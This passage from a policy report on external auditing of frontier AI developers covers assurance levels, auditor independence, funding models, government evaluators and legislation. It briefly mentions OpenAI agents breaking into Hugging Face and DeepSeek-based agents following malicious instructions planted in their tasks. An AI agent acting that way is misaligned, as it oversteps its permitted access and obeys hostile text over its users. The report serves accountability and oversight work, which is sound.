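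The forum lets developers decide when to bring in assessors and what to ask of them. A developer that knows its test is weak can therefore ask an assessor to confirm only that its staff ran the test correctly. The assessor's report may be accurate, but readers could easily take it as evidence that the model is safe.

### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes outside audits of AI developers. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit can justify. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

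| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months, with access to one system and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: Moderate | Months, with deeper access to several systems, internal records and staff | Careless practice and cherry-picked results | Undisclosed systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
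| 3: High | Several years, with full access to models and company activities | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: Very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

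Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every developer whose models are within a year of the best, and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for catching motivated design, because auditors first get the developer's internal test records at level 2. They need those records to catch a developer that uses weak elicitation or publishes its most convenient results. They don't need surprise inspections for this, since neither practice is necessarily fraud.

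The auditors would examine the company as well as its best-known model. Otherwise, they could correctly find that a public chatbot is well controlled but miss a more dangerous model that staff use internally. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid consulting for the companies they audit, to wait before moving between auditor and company, and to use standard contracts. From level 3, someone other than the audited company should fund the audit.

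Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid depending on one client. Other professions often start to worry when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees. An auditor with equally large clients would need at least seven to keep each below 15 per cent, and there are few frontier developers. They suggest that the limit may need to be higher for AI auditors, or that these auditors could take on other kinds of client.

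Some supporters of auditing also have interests of their own. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could win business if audits became compulsory. According to Fortune (2026), AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which works on AI insurance, and Fathom, which campaigns for licensed private verifiers. AVERI has also taken donations from employees of frontier developers, which METR does not allow. Somebody without a stake in auditing should check the estimates of cost and readiness, though these interests don't make the four levels a bad idea.

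### Staff who speak to evaluators

An auditor who interviews staff learns little if the staff are afraid to speak. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI said there had been a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe the violations further.

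Korbak said he was told he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

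Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell it something confidential. Outsiders can't settle the matter without seeing the policies and the messages. METR had already published a detailed report on the break-in in late August, but other employees may now say less to the next evaluator, whatever the real reason for the dismissals. The three researchers feared that how people had communicated about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

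A developer can reduce this risk by agreeing in writing on who may speak to the evaluator and what they may share before an assessment starts. If a dispute arises, someone outside the management chain could read the messages and decide whether the employee broke the agreement. For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers.

### Who should pay

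The scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and AI developers have to pay them for oversight. Dean Ball has argued for a related system, which Fathom turned into model legislation. The private bodies in such schemes are often called independent verification organisations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that the government would set the safety outcomes and competing verifiers would check whether companies achieve them, so no company would write and grade its own test. Supporters also expect private experts to keep up with the technology better than a government agency could.

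AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would usually choose and pay the verifiers. Verifiers would then compete partly by being lenient. The best reply is to keep the licences and take the choice away from developers, as Gujarat did with its plants. A licensing authority could assign verifiers at a fixed fee. Assigning them by lot does little if only two verifiers understand biological weapons, but an assigned verifier at least wouldn't need to please the developer to get its next job.

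AI Frontiers would instead make developers buy liability insurance. Insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated the risk, so they would have a reason to demand honest assessments. However, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers have been excluding AI from their policies and lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. It suggests a national database of AI incidents and a federal scheme to cover catastrophes too large for private insurers.

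Insurance also works less well for the worst risks. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the developer's policy covers up to $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million. The insurer would have no financial reason to spend more than that on an assessment, even one that removed the danger. A government scheme that covered the rest of the damage would compensate victims without giving the insurer any more reason to look for the danger. Insurance seems better suited to frequent, moderate losses, which insurers can learn to price.

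Tech Policy Press published a proposal for frontier developers to pay into a common fund for assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. At the estimates above, ten level 2 audits a year would cost $10 million or more, which large developers could easily share. The forum represents the companies under assessment, but they could pay for the fund without running it if independent managers chose the evaluators and the companies could not withhold money after a bad result.

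Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to payment by the audited company. They do not choose between the options because there is little evidence on how well each works. METR's experience suggests that any alternative should also give evaluators a right of access, because a developer that can't cut off their funding may still be able to deny them access.

### Governments as evaluators

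A government institute doesn't depend on developers for income, and it can use classified information about weapons. Brundage and colleagues say tests by the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. They would still leave most audits to private bodies, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and to keep pace with the technology. The UK AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, shows that a government can partly overcome this problem.

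Governments also want particular results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. In a statement about international work on evaluation, NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement science. NIST has also renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium as the NIST AI Consortium and focused it on innovation and adoption.

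In July 2025 the White House asked CAISI to examine Chinese models for Chinese Communist Party talking points. That September, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance and security. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those using American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the findings as proof of American dominance and of the danger of relying on foreign AI.

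Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, replied in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that the evaluation was political and had found no backdoor or spyware. This is a fair objection to calling the models a foreign threat, but it doesn't address the finding about malicious instructions, since a model can be easy to hijack even if nobody planted a backdoor. The choice of comparison models also matters, because a company that wants to run a model on its own computers needs to compare DeepSeek with American models it can download. CAISI included one, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

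CAISI's superiors wanted this result, so it deserves less weight than the same result from a neutral body. But anyone can download DeepSeek's models and test them, which makes a slanted result easier to expose. Outsiders can't test an unreleased American model. If CAISI found an embarrassing weakness in one, it might have a political reason to keep quiet as well as good security reasons. CAISI could make its comparisons more convincing by committing in advance to publish the same measures for models from every country, or by running the tests jointly with institutes whose governments have different interests.

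### Registering a threshold without publishing the test

AISI reports that evaluators at an international meeting saw a tension between being open about their methods and avoiding the spread of dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can still preregister their plans, because Carro and colleagues' protocol allows private registration, and a cryptographic hash can prove to the public that nobody changed the private plan.

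A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can practically work backwards from the string to the document. A developer and an evaluator could use one as follows:

1. They write the full plan, including the questions, answers, scoring rules, tools, number of attempts and pass mark, and add a long random code.
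2. They publish the hash with a time stamp. They also publish the harmless parts of the plan, such as the pass mark and what the developer will do if the model reaches it.
3. A confidential panel reads the full plan before the test and can object to unsuitable questions or weak elicitation.
4. The evaluator runs the test and publishes the score.
5. The panel calculates the hash of the plan that the evaluator followed and announces whether it matches.

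Without the random code, an outsider who suspected that a short plan included a particular question could calculate the hash of each likely version of the plan and look for a match.

The public part should also allow for chance. Suppose human experts average 60 per cent on a 100-question test, and the developer promises safeguards for any model that matches them. If the pass mark is 60, a model exactly as good as the experts will miss it by chance nearly half the time, compared with about 2 times in 100 if the pass mark is 50. The lower mark will sometimes lead to safeguards for a weaker model, but it prevents the developer from deciding, after seeing a score of 57, that the model was obviously below the threshold.

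A matching hash proves only that the plan stayed the same. The panel still has to judge whether the test was any good, and it should see every plan registered for the model, not only the one the developer reveals. The developer also must not see the questions beforehand. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the tasks it shares.

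Running a test can reveal its questions to the developer, because they usually pass through the developer's computers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptography and special hardware that could hide the test from the developer and the model from the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models not in commercial use. For now, evaluators mostly have to rely on developers' promises not to keep the questions or train on them.

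### What the law requires

The European Union goes furthest towards requiring outside assessment. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs is presumed to comply with the AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

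The Act also gives the European Commission its own power to examine models. Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, describes draft rules that would extend this power to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to every level of access that the developer's employees have. This would help evaluators who can't learn enough by sending a model questions, but it would also create more opportunities for theft. In a project supported by Google, RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, weighs different levels of access against security risks and calls for shared definitions of those levels.

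In the United States, California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an advocate from Fathom complains that developers are still left to assess themselves. Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five licensed verifiers, whose certificates would help companies defend themselves in court. A California bill to give certified developers stronger legal protection failed, according to AI Frontiers. Such protections encourage companies to accept assessment, but they also make a lenient verifier more valuable to those companies.

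Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- **The FRONTIER Act.** The version introduced in July would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. A later revision sets no binding federal safety standards.
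- **The MONITOR Act.** Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

Government evaluators with a legal right of access would not need to offer a developer the option to withdraw quietly. But they would work for a government that also wants American AI to succeed, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.
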